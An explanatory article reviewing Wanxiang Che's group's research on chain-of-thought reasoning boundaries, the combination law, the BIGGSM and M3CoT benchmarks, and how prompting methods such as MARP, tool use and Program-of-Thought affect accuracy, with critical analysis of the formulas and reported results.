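# Wanxiang Che's research on chain-of-thought reasoning: reasoning boundaries, M3CoT and the long chain-of-thought survey

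## What a reasoning boundary is and how it is measured

Wanxiang Che is a professor of computer science at Harbin Institute of Technology in China, where he works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He studies how far a large language model can reason step by step before its answers go wrong. He does this work with Qiguang Chen, a doctoral student at Harbin, and Libo Qin, a Harbin graduate who is now a professor at Central South University in Changsha.

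In chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before it gives its answer. In an example from Qin, Chen and colleagues' conference slides, Xiaoming has 5 ping-pong balls and buys 2 packs of 3. The model first writes that the packs hold 2 × 3 = 6 balls, then that 5 + 6 = 11, and then answers 11. Even this small problem requires the model to plan the steps, multiplying before adding, and to calculate each one correctly. The model can fail at either without failing at the other, and much of the group's work depends on distinguishing the two.

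The group presented its main result, the reasoning boundary framework (RBF), at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 and extended it in 2025 as RBF++. M3CoT, also from 2024, is a benchmark of questions that require several steps of reasoning over an image and a text together. In 2025 the group also published a survey of long chain-of-thought, the far longer reasoning that newer models write.

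By 2024 researchers knew that chain-of-thought had limits. Guhao Feng and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds that the length of the input limits what a model can calculate in a single step. Zhen Bi and colleagues had trained models on code solutions of varying difficulty and found a level of complexity above which the models no longer learned. In *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) objected that such work was mostly qualitative. It showed that a limit existed but did not measure it for a particular model, so nobody could compare two ways of prompting by how much they raised it. It also gave little guidance on how to raise the limit.

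### The definition

Their proposal was the reasoning boundary: the greatest problem difficulty at which a given model still reaches a chosen accuracy on a given task. In symbols:

B(t|m) = sup{d : Acc(t|d,m) = K}

Here m is the model, t is the task (for example, multiplication), and d is the difficulty of a problem, measured by something countable, such as the number of steps in the solution or the size of a product. Acc(t|d,m) is the share of problems of difficulty d that the model gets right, and K is the required accuracy. "Sup", short for supremum, is in practice the largest d in the set. With K at 90%, the formula gives the difficulty up to which the model is nearly always right (its 90% boundary), and with K at 10%, the difficulty beyond which it is nearly always wrong.

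As written, the formula requires accuracy to equal K exactly, which rarely happens with real test data. *RBF++* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses "Acc ≤ K" instead, but that cannot be the intended condition. Accuracy tends to fall as problems get harder, so there is no greatest difficulty at which it is, for example, 90% or less. The paper's sentence introducing the formula describes the boundary as the greatest difficulty at which accuracy exceeds the threshold. That definition is the one to use, with "≥" in place of "≤" in the formula.

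To find a boundary, Chen and colleagues fixed the prompt and ran a binary search over difficulty. They tested the model in the middle of the range, discarded half the range depending on whether it cleared the threshold, and repeated. Their standard prompt contained three worked examples. They searched for the difficulty at which accuracy over all the easier problems is about 90%, which differs slightly from the formula, where accuracy is measured at that difficulty alone.

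For example, suppose accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% at difficulty 0 to zero at difficulty 10, and the test problems are evenly spread. The formula puts the 90% boundary at difficulty 1. The search puts it at difficulty 2, where the model gets only 80% of problems right. A 90% boundary found this way is therefore somewhat generous, and accuracy on the hardest problems inside it may be below 90%. The same rule would hardly work for the 10% boundary, because the easy problems would keep the average above 10% long after the model had begun to fail at everything. The paper's only example of the procedure is the 90% case.

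A reasoning boundary describes a model for a given prompt, threshold and scale of difficulty. Chen and colleagues treat it as fixed only for "one model, one task, and one prompt type". A published boundary is of little use to someone whose prompt is nothing like the one in the experiment.

### BIGGSM

Measuring a boundary requires problems that range from trivial to too hard for the model to solve, with few gaps in difficulty. Che and his co-authors therefore built BIGGSM, a set of arithmetic word problems. It is named after GSM8K, a widely used collection of school-level word problems, and adapts some of its material.

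OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted the templates, which were everyday scenarios with blanks for the numbers. The authors corrected them and divided them into repeatable segments, so that one scenario could produce a short problem or a very long one. GPT-4 then wrote at least three variants of each template, and the authors filled in the blanks, using numbers from 1 to 100,000 for the multiplications. Three annotators checked whether each problem was correct, and the authors dropped those on which the annotators did not sufficiently agree. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

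The resulting 610 problems take between 1 and 16 steps, with calculations ranging in size from 6 to 300,000. Repeating segments is a sensible way to make long problems with little effort, but a 16-step problem in BIGGSM may be long without being intricate. A boundary measured on BIGGSM might therefore not hold for 16-step problems in which every step needs a new idea.

### What GPT-3.5-Turbo could do

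Most of the 2024 experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from the early ChatGPT period. In the plain arithmetic test, the model had to work out a single formula with randomly chosen whole numbers. It multiplied correctly more than 90% of the time for products up to 220,000 (roughly 470 × 470), but less than 10% of the time for products above two million (about 1,400 × 1,400), which is only a ninefold increase. Its accuracy in addition and subtraction held up to much larger numbers, around one quadrillion (1e15).

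To measure planning, a human annotator judged the plan the model wrote for each word problem. A plan counted as correct if its steps and operations were right, even if the arithmetic was wrong. Accuracy was above 90% for problems of fewer than two steps and below 10% for problems of more than four. The model did better when it wrote its plans as code, which the authors attributed to code's clearer logic.

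These planning figures are hard to reconcile with another result from Chen and colleagues, in which the same model answered 57% of BIGGSM correctly with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. If a correct answer requires a correct plan, and plans of more than four steps almost always failed, then more than half of the 610 problems must have had four steps or fewer. Otherwise, the annotators must have counted steps differently in plans and solutions. In either case, the four-step figure is approximate.

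The boundaries measured in 2024 are also out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* had presented a wide range of other new results, each of which took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Tests on a model that could not plan five steps of a word problem tell us almost nothing about where such systems fail. The group's own later tests, on models trained to reason at length, already put the boundaries much higher. The 2024 method is still usable, but anyone who wants to know the boundaries of a current model has to measure them again.

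### Three ranges, and what voting can do

The 90% and 10% boundaries divide problems into three ranges. In the feasible range the model solves more than 90% of problems, in the infeasible range less than 10%, and in the partly feasible range something in between. The papers abbreviate these as CFRB, CIRB and PFRB, and confusingly call the ranges "boundaries". The cut-offs are conventions, and 85% and 15% would have worked as well. The papers also claim that the ranges differ in kind, so that a model behaves differently in each.

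One of their tests adds little to this claim. When they removed the worked examples from the prompt, the model still produced correct reasoning 29.2% more often in the feasible range than elsewhere, and its accuracy in the infeasible range was around 9.5%. But they had already sorted the problems by accuracy, so a gap in accuracy was almost guaranteed. The test shows only that the gap does not depend on the examples.

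The test with self-consistency is more informative. Self-consistency, a method from Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, samples several chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common final answer. Chen and colleagues found that adding more chains significantly raised accuracy in the partly feasible range but did not raise it at all in the infeasible range. When they repeated the test on questions that combine images and text, voting made accuracy in the infeasible range somewhat worse.

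Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A vote among three chains is then right about 65% of the time, and larger votes do better. If the model is right only 5% of the time, the three-way vote is right less than 1% of the time, because voting favors whichever answer is most common. When the errors are scattered over many different answers, the right one can win with well under half the votes, so voting can help even where the model usually fails. This suggests that the benefit of voting probably fades gradually as problems get harder, with no sudden change at 10%, and that the three ranges are best read as parts of a continuum.

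The authors say that consensus among samples does not improve accuracy beyond the boundary. A fairly safe inference, though not one they draw, is that users should not rely on agreement to make up for a problem being too hard. Ten chains may arrive at the same number because the problem is easy or because the model makes the same mistake every time, and the vote looks identical in both cases. Someone who relies on a vote therefore needs a separate reason to think that the problem is within the model's reach.

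### Do models know their own boundaries?

Chen and colleagues think the model itself can partly supply that reason. Using a technique called Synthetic-CoT, they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to write its own problems with worked solutions, then checked which range each problem fell in. More than 65% were in the feasible range, and the model was more accurate on these than on the rest. The researchers concluded that language models have "an intrinsic understanding" of their own boundaries.

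Another explanation is that models write easy problems because most problems in their training text are easy. School exercises tend to be short and to use small or round numbers, so a program that imitated them would produce mostly feasible problems even if it had no information about its own abilities.

A figure caption in the 2025 paper makes this explanation more plausible. Chen and colleagues note there that all the problems in the infeasible range were special cases such as 25,000 × 1,000, and that they had obtained no real infeasible samples. The product in that example is 25 million, far above the two-million mark, so a scale based on the size of the product classes it as infeasible, even though anyone can solve it by adding three zeros to 25,000. The lack of truly infeasible problems can be read as support for Chen and colleagues, since the model wrote none that it would really fail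 to solve. But a model imitating textbooks would also produce round numbers, and the experiment cannot show whether the model would recognise an infeasible problem that somebody else had set, which is the situation a user cares about. The example also shows a weakness in the scale, which ignores how many digits actually need work.

The results were similar in the version with images, where Chen and colleagues found over 56% of the generated problems in the feasible range and less than 1% in the infeasible range. The model's accuracy on the problems classed as feasible was 85.3%, below the 90% that defines the range, so the boundary did not hold exactly for problems the model had written itself.

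Two further experiments would help to separate the explanations. One is to give the same request to models of very different strength. If the models are using self-knowledge, the stronger one should write harder problems to match its higher boundary, but if they are imitating, both should write roughly the same exercises. The other is to show a model problems from all three ranges, ask whether it will solve them before it tries, and compare its forecasts with the results. Until someone runs experiments like these, the 65% figure is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

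Evidence from late 2026 on a related question, whether models hold back when they don't know a fact, is not encouraging. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on a broad range of topics that measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. This test differs from the one Chen and colleagues ran because it concerns missing facts rather than problems that are too long or too large, and a model could be poor at noticing the first and good at noticing the second. Still, unlike the problem-writing experiment, it tests how a model responds to a question that it cannot answer and did not choose. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its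 overall index in October, it gave separate weights to accuracy on this test and to not guessing. Astra's results show why the two need separate scores, since it had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test despite its high rate of guessing.

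## How separate limits combine, and what that implies for prompting

GPT-3.5-Turbo's boundaries for multiplication and for planning each describe a single ability. Most problems need both abilities at once, so neither boundary alone is enough to estimate how hard a problem the model can handle. Chen and colleagues proposed a formula, the combination law, that estimates the boundary of a task that needs several abilities from the boundary of each one. They then used it to explain why some ways of prompting a model work better than others.

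### The formula

For a word problem that needs calculation (c) and planning (p), the law is:

B(c,p) = 1 / ( N1/(B(c) − b1) + N2/(B(p) − b2) )

B(c) is the calculation boundary, the largest calculation the model can do in one step at the chosen accuracy. B(p) is the planning boundary, the largest number of steps it can plan. B(c) runs to hundreds of thousands and B(p) to single digits, so the formula needs constants to put them on a common scale. N1 and N2 set how much each ability counts, and b1 and b2 shift the zero points. The authors fit all four to data, separately for each task and prompting strategy. In RBF++, Chen and colleagues fold the constants into the boundaries, and the formula for these "normalised" values is simpler: B = 1 / (1/B(c) + 1/B(p)).

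The same arithmetic applies to a worker who does two jobs in turn. Someone who can wash 6 cars an hour, or wax 4, needs 10 minutes to wash a car and 15 to wax it. Doing both takes 25 minutes, so the worker finishes 2.4 cars an hour.

Suppose a model has an invented normalised calculation boundary of 6 and planning boundary of 4. Its combined boundary is 2.4, lower than either. Doubling the calculation boundary to 12 raises the combined boundary to 3, while doubling the planning boundary to 8 raises it to about 3.4. Even perfect calculation would raise it only to 4, the planning boundary. Under this law, improving the weaker ability helps more, and improvements to the stronger one soon add little.

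### Where the formula comes from

The 2024 paper exists in two versions, which derive the law differently. In the older preprint, Chen and colleagues started from the reasonable principle that if one ability becomes unlimited, the combined boundary should depend only on the others. But for two abilities, they wrote the combined boundary as the sum of the separate ones. Boundaries of 6 and 4 would then combine to 10, so the model could handle harder problems when it had to plan and calculate than when it only had to calculate. They then applied the same sum to the reciprocals of the boundaries, which produces the harmonic form. The sum cannot hold for both the boundaries and their reciprocals, since 6 + 4 = 10 but 1/6 + 1/4 is not 1/10.

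The preprint's law also multiplied the denominator by (n − 1), where n is the number of abilities. For two abilities this factor is 1 and has no effect, but for three it is 2. If the constants stay the same, giving the model in the example a third, unlimited ability would then cut its combined boundary from 2.4 to 1.2, which contradicts the principle the derivation started from. The factor also stops matching the derivation at four abilities, where the derivation gives 6 instead of 3.

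The version in the conference proceedings drops both the sum and the factor, and RBF++ repeats the newer argument. In that argument, Chen and colleagues assume that the difficulties of the component tasks add up and that a boundary is the reciprocal of a difficulty. The harmonic form then follows almost immediately, just as the car washer's minutes add up to give the hourly rate. This argument is at least consistent, but it depends on the assumption that difficulties add, which the paper states as a definition and does not argue for.

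Qin and colleagues acknowledge this in the checklist that NeurIPS requires with each paper. They answered that the question about complete and correct proofs did not apply because they provide "more of an empirical formula". In their conference slides, they call the law a hypothesis.

There is a better argument for the harmonic form, though it does not appear in the papers. If the model has a fixed chance of planning correctly at every step and a separate, fixed chance of calculating correctly, its chance of completing a whole chain correctly is the product of all these chances. For example, a model that could plan 4 steps or calculate 6 steps, each with 90% reliability, would get about 97.4% of single planning steps and 98.3% of single calculations right. It would get both right about 95.7% of the time, so its 90% boundary for doing both would be 2.4 steps, exactly as the law predicts.

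GPT-3.5-Turbo did not fail in this way. If the chance of error at each step were fixed, accuracy would decline slowly, and the 10% boundary would be about 22 times the 90% boundary. For planning, it was only about twice as high. The measurements are rough, but that can't explain so large a difference. Errors must have become more likely as the plans got longer, and in that case the argument no longer gives the harmonic form in general.

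### How well it fits

The case for the law therefore depends on the experiments. The simplest used formulas such as (1 + 2) × 3 − 4. GPT-3.5-Turbo could add and subtract enormous numbers, so Chen and colleagues measured calculation by the size of the largest multiplication and planning by the number of operations. They used the same measures for the word problems in BIGGSM.

They also tried the law outside arithmetic. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require a model to connect facts from several documents, they measured planning by the number of connections, or "hops", and knowledge by the number of named entities in each hop, which a separate program counted. For mathematics problems in several languages, they added language as a third ability and measured it by the model's accuracy when it answered without a chain of thought. That measure is doubtful because a model that answers a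 mathematics problem in Thai without showing its work still has to plan and calculate, so the score mixes language with the other two abilities.

Chen and colleagues report that the results on word problems fully match the law, and they describe the other tasks in similar terms. They show the agreement in plots where each dot is a problem, placed by its number of steps and the size of its largest calculation, and marked as solved or not. Two curves separate the feasible, partly feasible and infeasible ranges. The papers do not give a goodness-of-fit figure, print the fitted constants or compare the law with any other formula.

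These omissions matter because the formula is flexible. The authors fitted the constants on a development set or, where there was none, on 20% of the test set, which for BIGGSM would be about 122 problems. They chose the levels of the two curves by searching for 90% and 10% accuracy. In effect, they had five adjustable numbers to fit two smooth curves. Almost any sensible rule would produce curves that slope downward, since a problem with more steps leaves less room for large calculations.

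The plots also use the same symbols for a problem's demands as the law uses for a model's limits. It makes sense for a model's smaller limit to dominate, but not for a problem's smaller demand to do so. Applied to demands, the formula counts a problem with very little planning and an enormous multiplication as easy. The fitted offsets b1 and b2 may keep such problems off the plot, but readers cannot check without the values of these offsets. In the car-washing analogy, the worker can wash 6 cars in an hour, or wax 4, or wash 3 and wax 2. These combinations lie on a straight line, whereas the law gives a hyperbola. A straight line would be an obvious alternative to test, and it is closer to the authors' assumption that difficulties add.

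Two other results offer some support. When the model had a calculator, the observed boundary was close to the one the law predicted, although this comparison too is shown only as a plot. Across 25 models, a higher boundary was associated with higher accuracy on BIGGSM and on two established mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. This suggests that the boundary measures some aspect of mathematical ability, but it is weak evidence for the harmonic form, because most ways of combining two abilities into one score would also rank strong models above weak ones.

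### Are the abilities independent?

The derivation assumes that the separate boundaries are independent, so changing one does not affect the others. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and they write in their limitations section that cost and time kept them from discussing relations among the boundaries, such as one causing another. The framework allows for dependence through an extra constant in the denominator, which should be near zero when the abilities are independent. The researchers say it was typically zero in their experiments, but again give no values.

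The limits probably depend on each other to some extent. A wrong intermediate number can lead a model to choose the wrong next step, and a long plan leaves more text to keep track of during each calculation. One of the paper's prompts tells the model that the largest multiplication it can manage gets smaller as it does more operations in a step.

Related evidence comes from *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested a simple rule for independent questions. If a model answers one correctly 80% of the time and another 70% of the time, it should get both right 56% of the time. The researchers paired mathematics questions from different subjects, such as algebra and geometry, and gave ten reasoning models 250 pairs, along with each question on its own. The models departed a long way from the rule. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 means the total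 error is as large as the total predicted quantity (the logarithm of accuracy), the scores ranged from 0.69 to 2.37, and six of the ten models scored above 1.

Part of this is probably noise. Zhang and colleagues sampled only eight answers per question, and for easy questions the predicted logarithm is close to zero, so small errors look large. In their opening example, the model DeepSeek-R1 was right 38% of the time when asked to square 55, but 50% of the time when asked to sum 1 to 10 and square the result. If they used eight samples there too, the difference is a single answer.

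The experiment also does not test the combination law directly, because it joined two whole questions, while the law concerns two abilities within one question. But independence should hold easily for questions from different subjects. If accuracies do not combine neatly there, it is harder to assume that they do for planning and calculation, which alternate within the same chain of thought.

### Explaining why prompts work

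Chen and colleagues used the law to sort prompting methods into those that raise one of the model's boundaries and those that rearrange the solution to fit within the existing boundaries. The table gives GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on BIGGSM with each method, and the margins they reported.

| Method | What changes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought | Nothing | 57.00 ± 0.93 |
| Least-to-Most | The model splits the problem into sub-questions | 58.25 ± 3.28 |
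| Complex-CoT | The worked examples have more, simpler steps | 59.78 ± 0.60 |
| MARP | Fewer steps, each within stated limits | 64.37 ± 2.24 |
| Tool use | The model hands calculations to a tool | 71.64 ± 0.66 |
| Program-of-Thought | The model writes a program, which a computer runs | 78.25 ± 1.09 |
| Program-of-Thought with MARP | Both | 80.55 ± 2.40 |

#### Tools and programs

Tool use is the simplest application of the law. With a tool that never miscalculates, the calculation boundary becomes infinite, its term disappears from the formula, and only planning limits the model. In the earlier example, this raises the combined limit from 2.4 to 4. The gain of almost 15 percentage points on BIGGSM fits this account, but it also fits a simpler rule in which the weaker ability alone sets the limit, because many of the problems contain large multiplications that a calculator would help with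 under either rule.

Program-of-Thought also removes the calculation limit, so the law alone doesn't explain why it does better than an ordinary tool. Chen and colleagues attribute the further gain to the model planning better in code, which raises the planning boundary as well.

The authors do not discuss how this affects trust in the answers. Once a computer does the arithmetic, most of the remaining errors should be planning errors, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. The sums will be correct even when the answer is wrong, so it is more useful to check whether the program solves the problem that was asked.

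#### More steps or more sub-questions

Complex-CoT gives the model worked examples with more steps, which makes each calculation easier but the plan longer. By the law, this should help until planning becomes the bottleneck, and results that Chen and colleagues collected from earlier papers follow that pattern. On GSM8K, accuracy rose with the number of steps in the examples and then fell. On a set of problems that need only one equation, accuracy gradually declined as steps were added. The method beat plain chain-of-thought only on problems with solutions longer than two steps.

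Least-to-Most prompting asks the model to split a problem into sub-questions and answer them one by one. Each sub-question needs only a short plan, but the model also has to plan how to split the problem. The overall gain was 1.25 points, within the reported margin of 3.28, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the method helped.

The authors nevertheless offer two conflicting explanations for the small gain. In the main text, they say the model creates too many sub-questions, which makes the overall plan harder. In the appendix, they say it creates too few, with fewer than six in about 90% of problems, which leaves too much work in each one. Their chart does not support the 90% figure, because no three of its eight categories add up to more than 60%. One useful result in the appendix is that accuracy was about 64% when sub-questions took three steps or fewer and fell to zero when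 they took seven or more.

This shows a weakness in using the law to explain results after the fact. Nearly every prompt makes one part of a problem easier and another part harder, so any rise or fall in accuracy can be explained by saying that one effect outweighed the other. To predict the outcome, the authors would have to estimate both effects before running the test.

#### MARP

Chen and colleagues designed the "minimum acceptable reasoning path" (MARP) method to reduce both burdens. They prompt the model to do as many basic operations as it can in each step, up to five, and to keep the product of any multiplication below 150,000, which is safely under the model's 90% boundary of 220,000. For example, 700 × 400 = 280,000 is over the limit, so the model would have to split it, perhaps by calculating 700 × 200 = 140,000 and doubling the result.

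The authors also rewrote the worked examples. In one, Leo has two hours for a three-part homework assignment. He spends 25 minutes on the first part and twice as long on the second. The original solution takes four steps to find the time left for the third part. The MARP version takes two steps, 25 + 25 × 2 = 75 minutes for the first two parts and 60 × 2 − 75 = 45 minutes for the third.

MARP raised accuracy by more than seven points over plain chain-of-thought, a substantial gain for a change of wording, but it is unclear whether having fewer steps caused the gain. MARP removes steps, but Complex-CoT, which adds them, also did better than the plain prompt. If accuracy rose to a single peak and then fell as steps were added, only one of these changes could have been an improvement. The model's answers also stayed about the same length, going from about 97 tokens (words or pieces of words)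 to 95. The explicit limits or the new examples may account for much of the gain, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

Adding MARP to Program-of-Thought raised accuracy by another 2.3 points, which is within the reported margin. The published prompt for this combination still includes the limit on multiplication, which should be pointless under the paper's own law because a computer does the arithmetic.

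Chen and colleagues also tried MARP on HotpotQA, on medical questions and on StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps. The results table has impossible entries, such as an accuracy of 289.50, so its column headings are probably in the wrong order. If the last column is the accuracy, MARP raised it from 26.5% to 28.7% on HotpotQA, from 48.9% to 69.4% on the medical questions and from 63.9% to 74.1% on StrategyQA. These would be good results, especially the last two.

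The limit of 150,000 in the prompt suits GPT-3.5-Turbo. For a model with a higher calculation boundary, it would force unnecessary steps.

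## Reasoning over images: M3CoT and limits that cannot be measured directly

The combination law applies to abilities whose difficulty can be measured, for example by the number of steps in a plan or the size of the product in a multiplication. A question about a photograph or diagram also requires the model to interpret the image, and there is no agreed unit for how hard an image is to read. In 2025 the group tried to fit such abilities into its framework using M3CoT, a benchmark of image questions it had presented at the language-processing conference ACL in 2024. Two unrelated projects have similar names. *M3CoTBench* (2026) is a benchmark of medical images, and the "M3CoT" in *Towards Comprehensive Scene Understanding* (2025) is a prompting method for combining several views of a scene.

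### Three faults in earlier benchmarks

The usual test of step-by-step reasoning over images was ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. One trained model had scored 96.2% on it, compared with 88.4% for people. In *M3CoT*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) argued that such benchmarks were too easy. Models could answer some questions from the text alone, as in one example where the phrase "supports the plant" was enough. Many other questions needed the picture for only one step, such as recognising a feather, and the remaining steps needed only the text. The benchmarks also largely lacked questions on mathematics and everyday common sense.

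The authors set a stricter standard, under which at least two steps of the solution must need the image. They inspected a fifth of each earlier dataset by hand and found that only about 8% of ScienceQA questions met this standard. The highest share in any dataset they inspected was about 21%.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, describe an M3CoT question that meets the standard. The model has to name the season in a picture of a clock tower, a grassy area and bare trees. The bare trees suggest winter, but the plants on the ground are still growing, and together these observations point to autumn, the official answer. When Park and colleagues prompted a model only to describe the scene, it answered winter. Early spring might also fit the picture, so autumn is only the most likely answer. This kind of ambiguity may be one reason people do not score 100%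 on M3CoT.

### How the group built M3CoT

Chen and colleagues started from ScienceQA and dropped every question without an image. They then hid the remaining images, asked three experts which questions could be answered from the text alone, and dropped those too. This removed at least 30% of the questions. Next they dropped questions whose written solutions had fewer than two steps, and experts checked that the rest needed the image more than once.

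The authors adapted other datasets to cover the missing subjects. For mathematics, they took problems from MATH, a text-only dataset, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write the answer options, and turned formulas and the code for geometric figures into images. For common sense, they used Sherlock, a set of images annotated with visual clues, and had a language model write questions that drew on at least two clues. Six experts and three students spent about 510 hours annotating and rechecking the material, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.85.

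M3CoT has 11,459 questions. Chen and colleagues count 263 categories and give an average solution length of 294. *Interleaved-Modal Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which used the benchmark to test another method, gives 267 categories and 293 tokens. The training, validation and test sets add up to only 11,329 questions, and the authors do not explain the difference.

M3CoT's solutions average 10.9 steps, compared with 2.5 in ScienceQA. This gap probably overstates how much harder the questions are, because GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the ScienceQA solutions, and a wordier solution can have more steps without the question being any harder. Some of the mathematics pictures also show what was originally text, so the visual part of those questions may only require reading.

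### The 2024 results

The table shows accuracy on M3CoT when the models answered directly and when the prompt told them to think step by step. Random guessing gives 28.6%. The paper reports the average for three college students as 91.2% in one table and 91.6% in another.

| Model | Direct (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 (2B) | 23.17 | 18.68 |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 36.11 | 35.76 |
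| InstructBLIP (13B) | 35.94 | 36.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 36.63 | 35.81 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 27.05 | 39.52 |
| CogVLM (17B) | 37.19 | 38.91 |
| Gemini | 45.17 | 47.50 |
| GPT-4V | 56.95 | 62.60 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought helps only models with at least 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, shown in the table as 13B). The evidence for that threshold is weak. InstructBLIP-13B gained only 0.13 points, or about three questions. LLaVA-13B gained more than 12 points, but mainly because its direct answers were worse than guessing. With chain-of-thought, it scored less than three points higher than the smaller LLaVA did when answering directly. The gain for GPT-4V, OpenAI's image model at the time, is more convincing.

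When GPT-4V had to describe the image before reasoning, its accuracy fell to 53.5%, lower than when it answered directly. Adding worked examples did not improve on plain chain-of-thought either. The researchers also tested language models that could not see the image but could use vision tools. The best of these systems scored 34.3%, and the worst scored 14.6%, about half of what guessing would give. The researchers attribute these low scores to the models choosing the wrong tools because they could not see the image.

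Further training on M3CoT's own questions (fine-tuning) worked better. It raised LLaVA-13B to 59.5%, and a model with only 223 million parameters reached 44.9%.

### Later scores, and when asking for reasoning hurts

Models have since closed most of the gap with people. In *From Stages to States*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on the full benchmark without fine-tuning. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 83.0%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 81.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 80.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 76.8%. Stronger models have come out since. The remaining gap varies by subject. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 99% on language questions, compared with 98% for people, but only 64% on geometry, compared with 89% for people.

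Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to revise its own reasoning repeatedly. It reached 89.0%, but they report the best of several rounds of revision, which inflates the score. Ordinary fine-tuning had already raised the model from 62.8% to 84.7%, above every larger model they tested without fine-tuning. Such a large gain suggests that the model learned patterns specific to this dataset as well as reasoning, so a fine-tuned score is poor evidence of how a model would handle unfamiliar images.

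Asking for a chain of thought can now lower a model's accuracy. Park and colleagues tested 993 M3CoT questions on social science and social common sense. OpenAI's o1 answered 81.4% correctly when asked directly but 66.3% when told to reason step by step, and GPT-5.2 fell from 80.0% to 68.3%. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely changed. These results, which cover only the social questions, do not fit well with Yu and colleagues' results on the full benchmark. There, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66% and 80% on the two social categories, so its combined score must be below the 80.0% that Park and colleagues report for the older GPT-5.2 when asked directly. The two teams evidently tested in different ways, so only scores from the same paper can be safely compared.

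Reasoning models such as o1 already reason before they answer, so the "direct" condition did not remove their reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt added a second, visible chain. The results suggest that this extra chain hurt performance, but not that reasoning itself did. Other studies also find that writing out steps can interfere with perception. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that the effect of chain-of-thought varied across image tasks and suggested that extra steps may distract a model from tasks that mostly require perception. In *ReactBench* (2026), a test of whether models describe things that are not in the picture, chain-of-thought mostly lowered accuracy.

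### Replacing an ability with a constant

In RBF++, Chen and colleagues divide the work on an image question into planning (p), the operations within each step (o), and everything specific to the subject, including both knowledge and perception. Planning and operations enter the combination law as before. Subject-specific ability has no scale, so they replace its term with a constant, z:

B = 1 / ( 1/B(p) + 1/B(o) + z )

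In the earlier example, normalised boundaries of 6 and 4 gave a combined boundary of 2.4. If z is 1/12, the combined boundary drops to 2. Even if a model had unlimited planning and calculation ability, its combined boundary could not exceed 12, because z would remain.

To estimate z, the researchers have the model answer without a chain of thought. They assume that a direct answer involves no planning and no separate operations, so its accuracy reflects only knowledge and perception. This assumption is doubtful for the same reason as their measure of language ability, because a model that names the season in one word may still have combined the trees with the grass. They also do not explain how they convert accuracy into a value of z.

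They then split the subject-specific term into domain knowledge and perception, and treat only perception as constant. Such a split is always algebraically possible. For example, a term of 1/12 can be 1/18 for knowledge plus 1/36 for perception, or 1/24 for each. The split becomes informative only when someone measures at least one part separately.

The authors justify the constant on practical grounds. If perception is about equally demanding across a dataset, a researcher can hold it fixed and study planning and operations without first needing a theory of vision. They say that unmeasured abilities then affect only the constant, not the overall analysis. They tested the idea on M3CoT's natural science questions and report that the 90% and 10% boundaries fit the formula.

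A free constant like z can absorb errors in the law. A worse problem is that the plots provide no evidence that z is right, at least if the authors drew these curves as they did for text, by searching for the levels that gave 90% and 10% accuracy. Adding z then changes the number attached to a curve but not its shape. In the example, the same curve stands for a boundary of 2.4 without z and 2 with it. The plots would therefore look equally good for any value of z, including zero.

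A real test would fix z on one set of images and use it to predict the boundary on another. *Look on Demand* (2026) comes closer to separating the abilities. In one comparison on M3CoT, it kept the same language model for reasoning and replaced an older vision model with a newer one. Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 53.6% with the paper's own method, but only from 43.1% to 45.2% when the vision model captioned the picture before the reasoning began. This supports treating perception as a separate limit. It also suggests that the value of better perception depends on how the reasoning uses it, which fits poorly with representing perception as a fixed, independent term.

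Perception may be measurable after all. M3CoT's annotators had to identify which steps of a solution need the image, and the number of those steps would be a natural scale of difficulty. Another approach is to check each claim in a model's description of a picture. Park and colleagues did this for GPT-4o on a different benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and the picture supported 92% of the claims on which the judge reached a verdict. With nearly seven claims per description, more than 40% of the descriptions would contain at least one unsupported claim if errors were independent. For users, this suggests checking a model's description of the picture before its logic, since sound reasoning from a misread picture still gives a wrong answer.

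### Which prompts work on images

Chen and colleagues took the prompting methods from their text experiments and tested them on M3CoT with GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy in percent, overall and for four of the nine subject groups.

| Method | All questions | Natural science | Social science | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought | 68.68 | 74.07 | 56.85 | 39.29 | 28.75 |
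| MARP | 67.82 | 68.84 | 58.44 | 39.29 | 37.50 |
| Complex-CoT | 66.95 | 71.65 | 56.69 | 32.14 | 28.75 |
| Least-to-Most | 65.88 | 66.67 | 56.05 | 37.14 | 45.00 |
| MARP++ | 73.77 | 78.93 | 65.13 | 43.57 | 41.25 |

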